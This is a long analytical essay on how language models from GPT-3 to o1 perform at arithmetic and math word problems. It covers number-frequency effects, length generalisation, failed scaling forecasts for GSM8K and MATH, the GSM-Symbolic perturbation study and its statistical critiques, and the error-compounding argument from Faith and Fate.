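With two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems with common numbers than on those with rare ones. The gap was almost as large with sixteen examples. For addition, where GPT-J got about nine in ten problems right, the gap was around 16 points. Even the "rare" numbers in this test occurred millions of times in the training data. GPT-J's multiplication accuracy was more than 20 points higher on problems that began with 24 than on those that began with 23. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well on both.

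This is a large effect, but it is a correlation, and common numbers are often easy ones. Small and round numbers are everywhere in text, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is less work than multiplying by 87 however often one has seen it. Comparing 23 with 24 partly deals with this, since they are about the same size. (24 is still the friendlier number, with more factors and a familiar set of multiples.)

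It is also unclear whether GPT-J memorised particular products or learned a general method that worked better on numbers it had seen more often. The gap widened to 89.9 points when Razeghi and colleagues ranked problems by how often the first number appeared near the right answer, which suggests memorisation. But easy products probably appear in text more often too.

The paper's best evidence that a number's frequency in the training data need not affect accuracy came from converting decades into years. Given eight examples, GPT-J did this almost perfectly, with very little difference in accuracy between common and rare numbers. The conversion only requires adding a zero, and the model seems to have learned a rule that simple for rare numbers as well as common ones.

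Singh and Strouse later looked for a frequency effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found no strong one. They had no access to the training text and estimated frequency from the order in which the tokeniser had formed its tokens, so they could have missed a moderate effect. The question remains open for GPT-3, although the work on GPT-J makes it unlikely that GPT-3 was as accurate at multiplying 23 as at multiplying 24.

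### Numbers longer than any in training

Addition follows the same rule however long the numbers are, so a model that learns the rule from short numbers should be able to add longer ones. Researchers call this length generalisation. Nogueira and colleagues trained T5 models of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, on numbers of up to fifteen digits and tested them on twenty-digit numbers. All three scored zero, even with the place markers that had worked well on numbers of the lengths used in training. They wrote that "neither larger models, more compute, nor more data" appeared able to solve this, and called it untenable to expect that bigger models and better training objectives would be enough to produce reasoning.

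One experiment gave decent evidence that more training examples did not help a model add numbers longer than those it had trained on. A 770-million-parameter model trained on numbers of up to thirty digits got between 20% and 50% of sixty-digit sums right, and this range was about the same with 100,000 training examples as with 10 million.

The claim about larger models was weaker, because some of their own results point the other way. When they trained on up to fifty digits and tested on sixty, accuracy on addition was as follows:

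| Parameters | Accuracy on sixty-digit additions |
|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.4% |
| 220 million | 86.2% |
| 770 million | 44.2% |
| 3 billion | 98.8% |

Nogueira and colleagues report that accuracy could change by 20 to 40 points when they only regenerated the training problems. Still, the largest model did best, and they acknowledge that larger models might handle numbers of unfamiliar length better. They left out the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, because of its cost, and even that model would have been a sixteenth the size of GPT-3. Their experiments show that these models had not learned a rule that works at any length, but a general claim about scale would need a much wider range of model sizes.

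Nogueira and colleagues print one answer in which the model labelled the places correctly from 10<sup>60</sup> down to 10<sup>38</sup>, skipped to 10<sup>27</sup>, and then continued in the right order to the end. Failing to keep track of position in a long number is a different problem from being unable to add. They recommended work on tokenisers and on how networks represent position, so even on their account, a change of design might remove the obstacle.

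### Forecasting GPT-4

The LessWrong thread shows how people used these scores to predict the next model. It dates from before GPT-4 existed. One participant proposed settling bets on a GPT model that OpenAI would release before the end of 2022, with at least ten times GPT-3's parameters. (GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI did not publish its size.)

Somebody wrote that they would be surprised if GPT-4 could multiply five- or six-digit numbers with more than 90% accuracy, though they expected it to be pretty good at addition. Another participant thought that a model ten to a hundred times larger than GPT-3 might manage it. A third tried to calculate how large the model would have to be, starting from two observations:

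- Going from 13 to 175 billion parameters, a factor of about 13.5, had raised two-digit multiplication from roughly 10% to 30%. So each such step would triple accuracy.
- GPT-3 got nearly all two-digit subtractions right but only about 10% of five-digit ones. So a model that had mastered two-digit multiplication would get about 10% of five-digit products right.

The steps then seem to go like this:

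| Size | Two-digit products | Five-digit products |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 30% | – |
| × 13.5 = 2.4 trillion | about 90–100% | about 10% |
| × 13.5 = 32 trillion | | 30% |
| × 13.5 = 430 trillion | | 90% |

The commenter rounded this to about 400 trillion parameters. A participant making the same three-step argument about tax returns offered an even one-dollar bet that GPT-7 would do the necessary multiplication with 90% accuracy.

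The growth rate in the first observation comes from a single pair of models. In the same series, doubling the size from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters raised the multiplication score by only one point, so there was no steady rate to extrapolate. Accuracy also cannot triple again once it has passed a third.

The estimate of five-digit multiplication accuracy was too optimistic because it relied on subtraction scores. A five-digit subtraction has two and a half times as many columns as a two-digit one, but a five-digit multiplication takes 25 single-digit products instead of 4. Someone who had mastered two-digit multiplication would probably lose more accuracy at five digits than the subtraction scores suggest.

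The answer was too high mainly because the calculation assumed that only model size would change. GPT-J had already given reason to doubt this. With about 6 billion parameters, it got around 90% of its additions right in the test by Razeghi and colleagues, whereas the 6.7-billion-parameter model in OpenAI's series got 12% of two-digit additions right. The tests differed, and GPT-J's used somewhat easier numbers, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. The two models had similar tokenisers, so the training text is the most likely explanation. Someone in the thread replied that a new tokeniser or design might change the result, and another comment pointed out that a developer can easily generate correct multiplications to train on. The calculation also ignored written-out steps and tools, which later models had. A similar extrapolation for grade-school word problems was wrong for much the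 same reasons.

The forecaster's doubt about five- and six-digit multiplication was right for GPT-4's direct answers. Dziri (2023) reported in *Faith and fate* that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, so it could not have reached 90% on six-digit numbers. The forecaster's hopes for addition were also met, at least when the numbers were written with commas.

The forecast did not specify whether GPT-4 could write out steps, which was an important omission. *GPT-4 Multiplication Competition*, a 2023 forum post, describes a model that could explain clever multiplication algorithms and reliably multiply two-digit numbers, but needed "some hand-holding" to apply an algorithm to longer ones. The goal of the competition was to find the shortest prompt that would get GPT-4 past 75% on six-digit numbers. Someone in the earlier thread had already asked how anyone would know they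 had found the right prompt.

Even a sensible prompt could fail to improve GPT-3's arithmetic. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* reports a test in which GPT-3 was given three solved examples, with or without written-out steps, and then tried on a hundred pairs of numbers at each length. At first the steps did not help. The paper suggests that the layout may have been poor, or that GPT-3 may have been too used to the plain question-and-answer format. A forecast about what GPT-4 could multiply therefore needed to specify who would write the prompt and how much effort they would put into it.

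### Were the jumps real?

GPT-3's arithmetic also became a test case in an argument about whether anyone can forecast a larger model's abilities from smaller ones. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Three-digit addition in OpenAI's series fits this definition well. Accuracy stayed below 1% as the models grew more than fiftyfold, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. A forecaster who had seen only those models could hardly have guessed that a larger one would reach 80%.

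Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3 to test their claim that exact-match scoring creates sudden jumps in scores as models get larger. They had models of several sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then counted the wrong digits or tokens in each answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily with model size. With enough test problems, even the small models' exact-match scores were above chance. These models had seemed completely unable to do the arithmetic because shorter tests missed their rare correct answers.

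A rough calculation with Brown and colleagues' scores shows how much the measure matters. If a three-digit sum needs three independent correct digits, the cube root of each score gives the accuracy per digit:

| Parameters | Whole answer right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 0.8% | 20% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

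Measured by accuracy per digit, the last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, looks like a doubling instead of a nearly tenfold increase. That step is also a much larger increase in model size than the others, with no models tested in between. Accuracy per digit still improves unevenly, hardly changing between the first two models and then doubling. The calculation relies on a weak independence assumption, so it can't settle whether that unevenness is real.

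If Wei and colleagues are right, a model's failure at a sum is poor evidence of how the next model will do, so critics can't use it to predict a stall and optimists can't promise that more parameters will fix it. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, forecasters should extrapolate the error rate per digit and then convert the result into whole-answer scores. The LessWrong commenter instead extrapolated whole-answer scores directly, which are the least regular numbers available.

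Schaeffer and colleagues already had the results for the large models when they showed that the curve was smooth. A forecaster has to choose the right measure beforehand, which is harder when a task has no obvious equivalent of a digit to score.

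## Grade-school word problems, 2021–2025

In 2021 researchers turned from plain arithmetic to word problems, which require a model to work out which calculations to do before doing them. Two test sets from that year, GSM8K and MATH, came with estimates of how large a language model would have to be to reach a target score if the existing trend continued. Both estimates were enormous, but by the middle of 2022 a vastly smaller model had passed one of the targets and come within two points of the other. Critics then asked whether the high scores came from reasoning or from having seen similar problems, and in 2024 a group at Apple tried to find out by changing the problems.

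### Two tests and their trend lines

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that OpenAI paid people to write. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In one, a kennel has three German Shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms of food a day each, and two Bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms each. How much food do the dogs need for a week? (147 kilograms.)

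Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on worked solutions and gave them a calculator. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems. The largest, with 175 billion, did much better but answered the kennel problem incorrectly. It multiplied 5 by 7 and 3 by 7 and added the results to get 56, as if there were one dog of each breed. The calculator couldn't help because the arithmetic was correct.

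"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of its grade-school problems. To "naively extrapolate" to that size, the paper assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in model size adds the same number of percentage points to the share of problems solved.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much harder set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven: one pair of yellows and six pairs of two different colours. The models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. GPT-3 scored 5.2%,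 and the best score came from a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters that had been trained on millions of extra exercises.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave twenty of the problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got eight right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got eighteen right and missed the other two because of arithmetic slips.

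On a log-linear trend, they wrote, a model would need "around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters" to reach 40%, which they called impractical. A straight line through the smallest and largest GPT-2 models gives the same figure. The smallest had 0.1 billion parameters and scored 5.4%, so a fifteenfold increase in size had added 1.5 points:

points per tenfold increase = (6.9 − 5.4) / log<sub>10</sub>(15) ≈ 1.28

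tenfold increases needed = (40 − 6.9) / 1.28 ≈ 26

Multiplying 1.5 billion by ten 26 times gives about 10<sup>35</sup>.

The result is very sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the larger model had solved another 25 of the 5,000 test problems, it would have scored 7.4%, and the same line would have given about 10<sup>28</sup> parameters, several million times fewer. Like the estimate of 400 trillion parameters for five-digit multiplication, it extrapolates very far from a small difference between a few models.

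Both papers also reported more efficient ways to improve accuracy than adding parameters. On MATH, the extra exercises raised accuracy about as much as a 130-fold increase in model size. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, called a verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. The first model wrote a hundred solutions to each problem, and the program kept the one the verifier rated highest. This method raised accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size, and it solved the kennel problem correctly.

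### What broke the trend

In an early test on MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues found that having their best GPT-2 model write a full solution before its answer lowered accuracy from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes in a solution led to errors in later steps, and thought that written steps might help once models wrote more reliably.

On GSM8K the steps already helped. When Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model to answer directly, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

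Nye and colleagues got similar results with the scratchpad. They fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on additions of one to eight digits, then tested them on nine and ten. Models that answered directly failed on the longer numbers at every size, while those with a scratchpad improved steadily with size. This was encouraging because Nogueira and colleagues had found little sign that larger models would cope with unfamiliar lengths, although the test covered only one or two extra digits. With four solved examples in the prompt, the scratchpad also raised a 137-billion-parameter model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%.

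Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a large model could solve more word problems without extra training. They put eight word problems in the prompt, with the reasoning for each written out. This change alone raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from about 18% to 57%, higher than the score of the fine-tuned GPT-3 with its verifier.

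The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly, which fits what Hendrycks and colleagues had seen in GPT-2. Written steps did help the 6-billion-parameter model in the GSM8K experiments, probably because it had trained on thousands of worked solutions. So the 2021 result on MATH showed only that written steps failed in a small model, and it would have been a poor reason to give up on the method.

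Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps help. To check whether the extra tokens help by allowing more computation, they had the models write a row of dots as long as the necessary equation before answering. Scores stayed about the same as for direct answers. To check whether an explanation helps the model recall relevant facts, they put the explanation after the answer, and again scores did not improve. So the benefit seems to depend on what the steps contain and on the model having them available when it writes the answer.

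They then read a sample of solutions by LaMDA, an older Google model. Of 50 solutions with the right final answer, 48 also had sound reasoning. Of 50 with the wrong answer, just under half were nearly right, with a slip such as a calculation error or one missing step. The rest contained a serious misunderstanding.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained a general language model further on technical material and had it write out its steps. The resulting model, Minerva, used no calculator or other tool. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) reports that Minerva scored about 50% on MATH and 78.5% on GSM8K. It attributes the gains largely to the written steps and to generating many solutions to each problem, then choosing among their answers.

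| Test | Target | Parameters needed on the 2021 trend | Minerva (540 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80% | 10<sup>16</sup> | 78.5% |
| MATH | 40% | 10<sup>35</sup> | about 50% |

On the GPT-2 line, a model of Minerva's size should have scored about 10% on MATH.

Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that they had been right to say size alone would not be enough and progress would need "new algorithmic advancements", since Minerva did rely on new methods. But the methods were fairly simple and took only about fifteen months to arrive. Size mattered as well, since writing out steps had not helped small models. Extrapolating from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters could not show that a larger model would be able to use a method that the smaller ones could not.

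### The forecasting contest

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of MATH, commissioned forecasts of progress on it through Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests. The best score was then about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how high the 2025 forecast was, and doubted that his own range would have extended to 50%.

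Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, three years before the forecasters expected. Steinhardt wrote in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) that progress had been much faster than predicted. Steinhardt added in a 2023 review, *AI forecasting two years in*, that the result was far into the upper tail of the forecasts, and that the experts Steinhardt had talked to had also underestimated progress.

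The forecasters still did much better than the trend line, which implied that no model anyone could build would reach 52%. They presumably allowed for new methods without knowing what these would be.

Forecasters adjusted after this, perhaps a little too much. On the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the median forecast for the 2023 date was 76.3%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 70.7% to 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, just below that range. For a later date, the median forecast was 97.2%.

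Neither test is now much use for telling strong models apart, and in May 2026 the research group behind Epoch AI's *AI in math* page titled a newsletter "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks". GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, already solved about 95% of GSM8K, and some of the remaining errors are due to faults in the test. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that just under 2% of the problems were faulty, and one of the three they printed as examples seems to be among them. In that problem, Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people have 3 each, two have 4 and one has 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The official solution adds an unexplained 3 to the 22 and gets 11, so a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

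### Changing the names and numbers

A high score on a public test is less impressive if the questions have leaked into the training text. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested for this by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates. They replaced the names and numbers with variables, added conditions to keep the answers whole numbers, and generated fifty new versions of each question that took the same steps to solve. They tested 25 models, prompted with eight worked examples to write out their steps.

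GSM-Symbolic includes harder versions of grade-school word problems, with one or two added conditions. In a question about the price of a phone call, for example, one added condition lowers the rate again after 25 minutes, and another gives a discount on large bills.

A last set of problems added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Llama 3 and o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, subtracted the five and answered 185.

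These are the scores, in percent, for some of the models:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
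| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They hypothesise that current language models cannot do this and instead try to reproduce steps seen in training. In their conclusion, they describe the models' reasoning as fragile and perhaps closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to logical reasoning.

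The second column of scores offers little support for this claim, at least for the best models. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed, and o1-mini's rose by 1.5. The clearer drops were in small models that anyone can download, and statisticians soon questioned many of those drops.

### Were the drops real?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov reanalysed the published scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought it striking that Gemma 2's accuracy varied by more than 12 points over the fifty sets of questions. But if a model has a 79% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, luck alone would give its scores a standard deviation of about 4 points, which is more than Gemma 2's 3.

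They also compared each model's score on the original questions with its average on the new ones. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results, for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, may be clerical errors, because each model's published score on the new questions is identical to that of a differently trained version of the same model, although the two versions' scores on the original questions are far apart. Ivanova and colleagues did find weak evidence of a general decline when they looked at groups of models together.

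Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version that they view reasoning differently. They argued that someone who understands a question should always get it right when only the names change, so the variation itself is a sign that understanding is missing. They accepted that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

This is a very demanding standard. The Olympiad gold medallist missed two MATH problems because of arithmetic slips, and nobody would conclude that the medallist can't reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people make very few such slips on problems this easy. They may well be right, but they did not measure it.

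Another, simpler explanation for part of the decline is that the new questions had larger numbers. In the published example template, the original question has 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two of the models added numbers of various lengths, and used the results to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in that template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is not much smaller than the model's total drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3, the estimated gap was under one point.

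Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic errors an unlikely cause of the large drops. They checked the equations in Gemma 2's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. If a typical solution has four equations, this difference would account for about two points of the eight-point drop. So larger numbers probably explain some of Gemma's decline but not most of it.

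Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on twenty of the original models, which let them compare each question with its own variants. Eight of the twenty showed a significant drop, before any correction for running twenty tests. They confirmed that the numbers in the new questions were larger overall, and after they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight.

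For the eight models, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, rewording them or replacing them with short computer programs. The causes seemed to differ from one model to another:

- Phi-2 still did worse on the new questions when the examples were reworded, but not when it wrote a program and the computer did the sums. This suggests that it could set up the problems but struggled with the arithmetic.
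- Gemma 2B did better when the examples began with a list of the quantities in the problem, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to what.
- Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, showed the drop only with the original prompt. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for these two except that the models were repeating learned patterns.

In the first case, a test meant to measure reasoning had partly measured arithmetic. This reverses the usual argument, in which critics take bad arithmetic as a sign of bad reasoning.

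Długosz and colleagues tested only models with under 30 billion parameters, and they left out OpenAI's models and any models newer than those on the original list. Their results therefore can't show how models from 2025 or 2026 would do on the changed questions.

### Harder questions and irrelevant clauses

The statistical criticism does not apply to the results for questions with irrelevant clauses. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on these questions, and called these the most interesting results in the study. Giving the models eight solved versions of the same question without the misleading clause did not generally help.

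Some of the errors are understandable. School problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a student who reads that five of the kiwis are small might well guess that the teacher wants them left out of the count. Ivanova and colleagues suggested telling the models that some information might be irrelevant, which would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from assuming that every fact matters.

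Other errors are harder to explain that way. In one problem, Liam buys erasers, notebooks and paper, and the task is to work out what he should pay at current prices, which are given. The problem also includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off everything and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier.

This is the study's best evidence for the critics' view, because a small change in wording led even the strongest model to do a calculation that the question had not asked for. It shows that irrelevant details easily misled these models. It is less clear whether they were unable to reason, since o1-preview still got 77% of these questions right, which would be hard without some way of telling which facts mattered.

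Models also differed on the harder questions. Adding two conditions cut Gemma 2's score nearly in half, from 79.1% to 41.8%, while o1-preview's rose from 92.7% to 94.0%. Some decline is expected if each extra step brings another chance of error, so Gemma 2's lower score doesn't by itself show that it was matching patterns.

Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on 10,000 questions with one extra condition. It got slightly better at those but worse at questions with two. They took this as a sign that more training data would not improve language models' reasoning. Yet they thought o1-preview's much better scores might come from better training data and changes in the later stages of its training. They made the same mistake people had made with the trend lines on GSM8K and MATH, treating the limits of one training method as the limits of language models in general.

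The changed questions were much better evidence about the models tested. If GPT-4o had only memorised the answers to GSM8K, its score would have fallen sharply when the numbers changed, but it barely moved. GPT-4o could still have learned a standard method for each type of problem, which would still work with new numbers. Adding irrelevant clauses was a better test of that, and GPT-4o's score fell to 63%.

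## GPT-4 and long multiplication: the claim of a built-in limit

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on long multiplication. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and ChatGPT got 55%. Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers might have a built-in weakness at any task that chains many steps together, and that more training of the same kind would not remove it. This was a stronger claim, about a simpler task, than the one the group at Apple made a year later after changing the names in word problems.

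The researchers wrote only that transformers "could be inherently limited" at such tasks, and they acknowledged that they lacked the money to train on far more data and did not have full access to GPT-4. Quanta Magazine was blunter in January 2025, writing under the headline *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* that recent results suggested "a hard limit to their abilities".

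### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri and colleagues measured how much work a problem takes by splitting it into elementary steps and drawing them as a graph. Each point in the graph is a number, with arrows leading to the numbers calculated from it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the answer ends in 3 and 6 carries over. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry makes 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of steps. Longer numbers make the graph deeper, and also wider, because there are more intermediate results to keep track of at once.

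Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest graphs to nearly zero on the largest. The same happened on two other tasks, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house and a problem about picking numbers from a list without picking any two that are next to each other.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, give exact scores for longer numbers. They put five solved examples in the prompt, either with or without working, and got these percentages of right answers:

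| Digits | GPT-4, direct answer | GPT-4, written-out steps | GPT-3.5, written-out steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 77 | 43 |
| 5 × 5 | 0 | 44 | 5 |
| 7 × 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 × 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 could rarely multiply four-digit numbers when it answered directly, but it usually succeeded when it wrote out the steps. Dziri and colleagues drew a comparison with people, who can multiply three-digit numbers once they have learned the rules, but most people also need to write out the steps. They also had the models pick their tokens partly at random, which can only lower accuracy on a task with one right answer. They did try prompts with written-out steps, and GPT-4 improved at most sizes, but its accuracy still fell to zero as the numbers grew.

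*ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (Bob, 2023) describes an attempt to teach GPT-4 the way one might teach a person, starting with a refresher on one-digit products. This worked for three-digit multiplication but not for four-digit. Bob had planned to include the four-digit failure in the title, but cut it after realising that the experiment had shown only that one particular prompt didn't work.

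### Training GPT-3 on 1.8 million products

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication questions and answers to test whether these models had failed because they had seen too little multiplication. They used all of the roughly 1.8 million problems up to four digits by two and three digits by three, holding back a fifth for checking. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

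They then fine-tuned it on multiplication problems of up to three digits by two, with the working written out. Again it was nearly perfect within that range and failed entirely outside it.

Finally, Dziri and colleagues tried training GPT-3 for much longer, because small networks sometimes memorise their training examples first and learn a general rule much later, an effect known as grokking. They trained it on question-answer pairs for 420,000 steps, which cost $50,000, and on worked solutions for 30,000 steps, which cost $40,000. Neither run improved accuracy on larger problems. Training on every multiplication problem up to five digits by five would have required about 9.1 billion examples, and they estimated the cost at $12 million without worked solutions or $700 million with them.

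They also tested whether the tokeniser was the cause by training a version of GPT-2 from scratch, with one token per digit, on 90 million products of up to four digits by four. It could not even do three-digit products. Much smaller networks have since learned much longer multiplications, so this result is odd and suggests a problem with the training recipe.

GPT-3's success on problems of the sizes it had been trained on deserves more attention than it got. GPT-3 was older and weaker than GPT-4, yet after this training it could directly answer problems of a size that GPT-4 often got wrong. So GPT-4's 59% can't have been a ceiling for transformers. The case for a built-in limit has to rest on GPT-3's failure at larger sizes, which showed that it had not learned a rule that works for numbers of any length.

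### Easy digits and familiar fragments

Even when GPT-4 got a product wrong, it often got the first and last digits right. Dziri and colleagues predicted this by calculating how much each digit of the question reveals about each digit of the answer:

relative information gain = [H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about a digit of the answer, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains given certain digits of the question. A gain of 1 means those digits determine the answer digit, and a gain of 0 means they give no information about it.

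The product of 4237 and 5484 is 23,235,708. The last digits, 7 and 4, multiply to 28, so the answer must end in 8 whatever the other digits are, and the gain for the last digit is exactly 1. Any number in the four thousands times any number in the five thousands lies between 20 and 30 million, so the answer must start with 2. Some other pairs of leading digits leave more than one possible first digit, so the average gain for the first digit is about 0.79. The leading digits give a gain of only 0.09 for the second digit of the answer. The middle digits depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers.

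Dziri and colleagues concluded that models learn these shortcuts and so give a false impression of working through the problem. That seems fair for the first digit, since finding it this way amounts to estimating. But multiplying the last digits and keeping the units is the first step of long multiplication, so a model that carried out the whole procedure correctly would do it too.

"Faith and Fate" made the broader claim that models match fragments of a problem to fragments seen in training. For each intermediate result in a model's working, the paper counted how often the whole chain of steps leading to it appeared in the fine-tuning data. Chains from problems the model got right appeared there significantly more often than chains from problems it got wrong.

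Like Razeghi and colleagues' finding about common numbers, this is only a correlation, and a chain that appears often may just be easy. Any method of multiplying, including the one taught in school, also reuses a small set of steps.

Dziri and colleagues had better evidence from the models' written working. They marked each intermediate result as fully correct, as a local error (right inputs, wrong calculation), as a propagated error (right calculation, wrong inputs) or as a restored one (right value, wrong calculation). Propagated errors usually outnumbered local ones, so the models were mostly reliable at single steps but failed when one error carried through the steps that followed. But on four-digit by two-digit products, a size outside the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one mistake, so the written working did not produce those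 answers. Dziri and colleagues suspect that many of these products, with their answers, appeared in the model's original training text.

### Why errors might pile up

*Faith and Fate* also makes a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on the test results for GPT-3 or GPT-4. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and that errors are independent. If a task takes n separate steps, and a wrong step hardly ever leads to the right answer by luck, then accuracy is at most about (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. This is the formula p<sup>n</sup> again, with p = 1 − ε.

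Many tasks are chains, in which each step works on the result of the one before. For these, Dziri and colleagues allow for a small chance c that a step on the wrong track gets back to the right value. If s<sub>n</sub> is the chance of being right after n steps, then

s<sub>n</sub> ≤ (1 − ε − c) × s<sub>n−1</sub> + c.

As the chain gets longer, this upper bound approaches c / (c + ε). The paper argues that c is normally far smaller than ε, because a model working from a wrong number would reach the right one only by accident. If so, accuracy again ends up near zero.

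LeCun, by then a critic of language models, gave a broader version of the argument in 2023. According to PPC Land, he presented it at a New York University seminar. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>, "assuming independence of errors". LeCun applied this to everything a language model writes, and concluded that such systems could not be made factual or controllable. A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), reproduces his summary, which says that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. He proposed abandoning autoregressive models, which produce each token from the ones before it.

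### Do the premises hold?

The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the argument holds only if the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and mistakes are never corrected.

A constant error rate is easy to check against the scores in the table above. If GPT-4's 77% on four-digit products came from a fixed chance of getting each of the 16 single-digit products right, that chance would imply the following:

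| Digits | Predicted with a constant error rate | GPT-4 with written-out steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 66% | 44% |
| 7 × 7 | 45% | 3% |
| 9 × 9 | 27% | 0% |

GPT-4 did much worse than compounding errors would predict. The prediction is rough because the working also includes additions, but they can't explain such a large gap at seven digits. GPT-4 must have been making more mistakes per step on longer numbers. The fine-tuned GPT-3 is an even clearer case, because it went from nearly perfect to useless when the numbers got slightly longer, and a few extra steps at the old error rate could not have done that. So the failures in *Faith and Fate* seem to reflect the models' difficulty with unfamiliar lengths, and are mostly not examples of the process that its theory describes.

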